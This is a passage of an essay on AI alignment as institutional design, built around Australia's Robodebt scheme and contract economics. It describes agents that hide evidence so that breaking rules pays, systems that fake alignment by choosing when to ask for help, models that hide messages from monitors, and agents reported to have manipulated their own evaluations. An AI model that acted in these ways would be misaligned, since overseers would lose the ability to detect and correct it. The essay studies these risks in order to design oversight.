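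Its proponents say this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also gives considerable power to whoever decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what people say. But a company that classes a user's late-night scrolling as a craving has overruled the user's choice. The company may be right, and the user may even agree on reflection, but the company would also be judging whether that is so.

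A better record of values probably wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because officials already had an accurate description of what the law required. The proposal's call for faster democratic regulation is more relevant, provided the regulator could act against the government itself.

### Unequal parties to the contract

The Australian government wrote the averaging rule, ran the calculation, sent the letters and chose which tribunal decisions to appeal. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Murphy described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and recipients. This asymmetry is a problem for any theory that treats an algorithm's goals as the terms of a contract, because the stronger side can write terms that suit it and then interpret them.

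Markets don't correct the imbalance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a perfect market maximises a measure of social welfare that gives little weight to people who start with little. A company that designs an algorithm around what customers will pay for is likely to reproduce that weighting.

The cost of going to court makes matters worse. The average Robodebt claim was about $4,100, while the class action cost $8.4 million in legal fees up to the first settlement. Nobody would spend that much to contest $4,100, but split among the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, the fees came to about $13 each. The class action let recipients match the government's resources, but Murphy thought it could not have gone ahead if a private law firm, Gordon Legal, hadn't agreed to work without payment unless it won.

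One reply is that inequality is why contracts need outside institutions. Cardozo upheld Otis Wood's contract partly by refusing to assume that Lady Duff-Gordon had put herself at his mercy. Murphy likewise thought the imbalance made it even more important for the government to establish a legal basis before demanding money.

That reply is right about courts that stay independent of the stronger side, but it is harder to apply when the stronger side pays for the institutions. Australia's 2015–16 budget introduced Robodebt and also ended funding for the Administrative Review Council, which monitored how well the country's system of administrative law was working. Kyrou doesn't suggest that the two decisions were connected, but he thinks the council would probably have called publicly for an end to Robodebt. A technology company can choose its own assessors and lobby the officials who license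 them, though it can't abolish a court.

### Agents that can escape a penalty

The fines in the simulated market could work because a program monitored what each firm produced. The same fine can fail against an agent that learns to hide the evidence. Suppose breaking a rule is worth $100 to the agent and the fine is $1,000. If the agent cuts its chance of being caught from 20% to 5%, the expected fine falls from $200 to $50, and breaking the rule becomes profitable. Fines also wouldn't deter an agent with no assets, even if it were always caught, because it couldn't pay them.

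Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish two kinds of system. An AI system is weakly strategic when its stated reward differs from what people want, so the system and the people each pursue their own goals, even at the other's expense. Even ordinary software can be weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system might rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they called their suggestions for strongly strategic systems speculative.

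One suggestion uses an economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to control decisions in practice. A supervisor with an off-switch has the right to stop a system, but she can't use the switch sensibly if the system controls what she knows. The model also implies that supervision has a drawback, because an agent that expects a well-informed boss to overrule it has less reason to investigate anything for itself.

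Another suggestion is to watch when a system asks for help. A badly misaligned system loses more when a human overrules it, because the human's choice is further from its own, so willingness to ask could be a sign of alignment. But a clever system could fake this sign by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with people. A supervisor would therefore have to look at what the system asks about as well as how often it asks.

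These questions are now pressing. According to Törnberg, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Agents that interfere with the people assessing them are at least close to strongly strategic.

Three papers from 2026 propose institutions for such agents. *Institutional AI* starts from evidence that training can fail even when the reward is correct. In one experiment, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end. The paper proposes a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions bring penalties and how reviewers handle the evidence. The aim is to make compliance the agent's best choice whatever goal it has learned.

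But the paper also cites studies in which models hid messages in innocent-looking text, which is a problem for monitoring as well as training.

Törnberg would attach responsibility to the people or organisations that operate agents, because an operator can't escape a debt by copying itself. Records of what each agent did and which model it ran on would support any claim. Decisions by agents would come with reasons and a right to an independent appeal. Where agents review each other's work, the reviewers should come from different operators and, if possible, different families of model, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. These are hypotheses Törnberg wants to test. Identifying the operator is necessary but not sufficient, since Australians always knew who operated Robodebt and that didn't prevent the harm it caused.

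In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building the institutions into the AI system. Separate modules for exploring, reasoning, storing knowledge, applying rules and adapting would compete for computing resources, and the rules module could penalise reckless exploration. Good behaviour would then be each module's best strategy. People would still choose the modules, set the terms of competition and monitor the results. They would also have to decide how to measure a module's performance, which brings back the problem of proxies. Chai concedes that any design can at most penalise misalignment and make it detectable and correctable.

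### The work left for technical alignment

Institutions can govern only agents whose behaviour they can observe and change, and building such agents is a technical problem. Agents need to report their actions truthfully even when the truth will bring a penalty. Supervisors need ways to examine a model's internal workings so that they don't depend on those reports alone. Developers need to be able to change an agent's objective without the agent resisting. *Institutional AI* therefore presents its controls as a supplement to training on human feedback.

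Better engineering wouldn't have fixed Robodebt, because the software did what the department wanted. A more capable system that was equally obedient to the department might have written more persuasive letters. The "law-following" agent that O'Keefe and colleagues propose could have done better, since it would refuse an unlawful order from its operator. But it would have had to weigh a statute that required actual fortnightly income against a government lawyer's opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort and an Ombudsman's report that approved the system. The tribunal's unpublished rulings would have made it much better at predicting what a court would decide, but the department controlled access to them.
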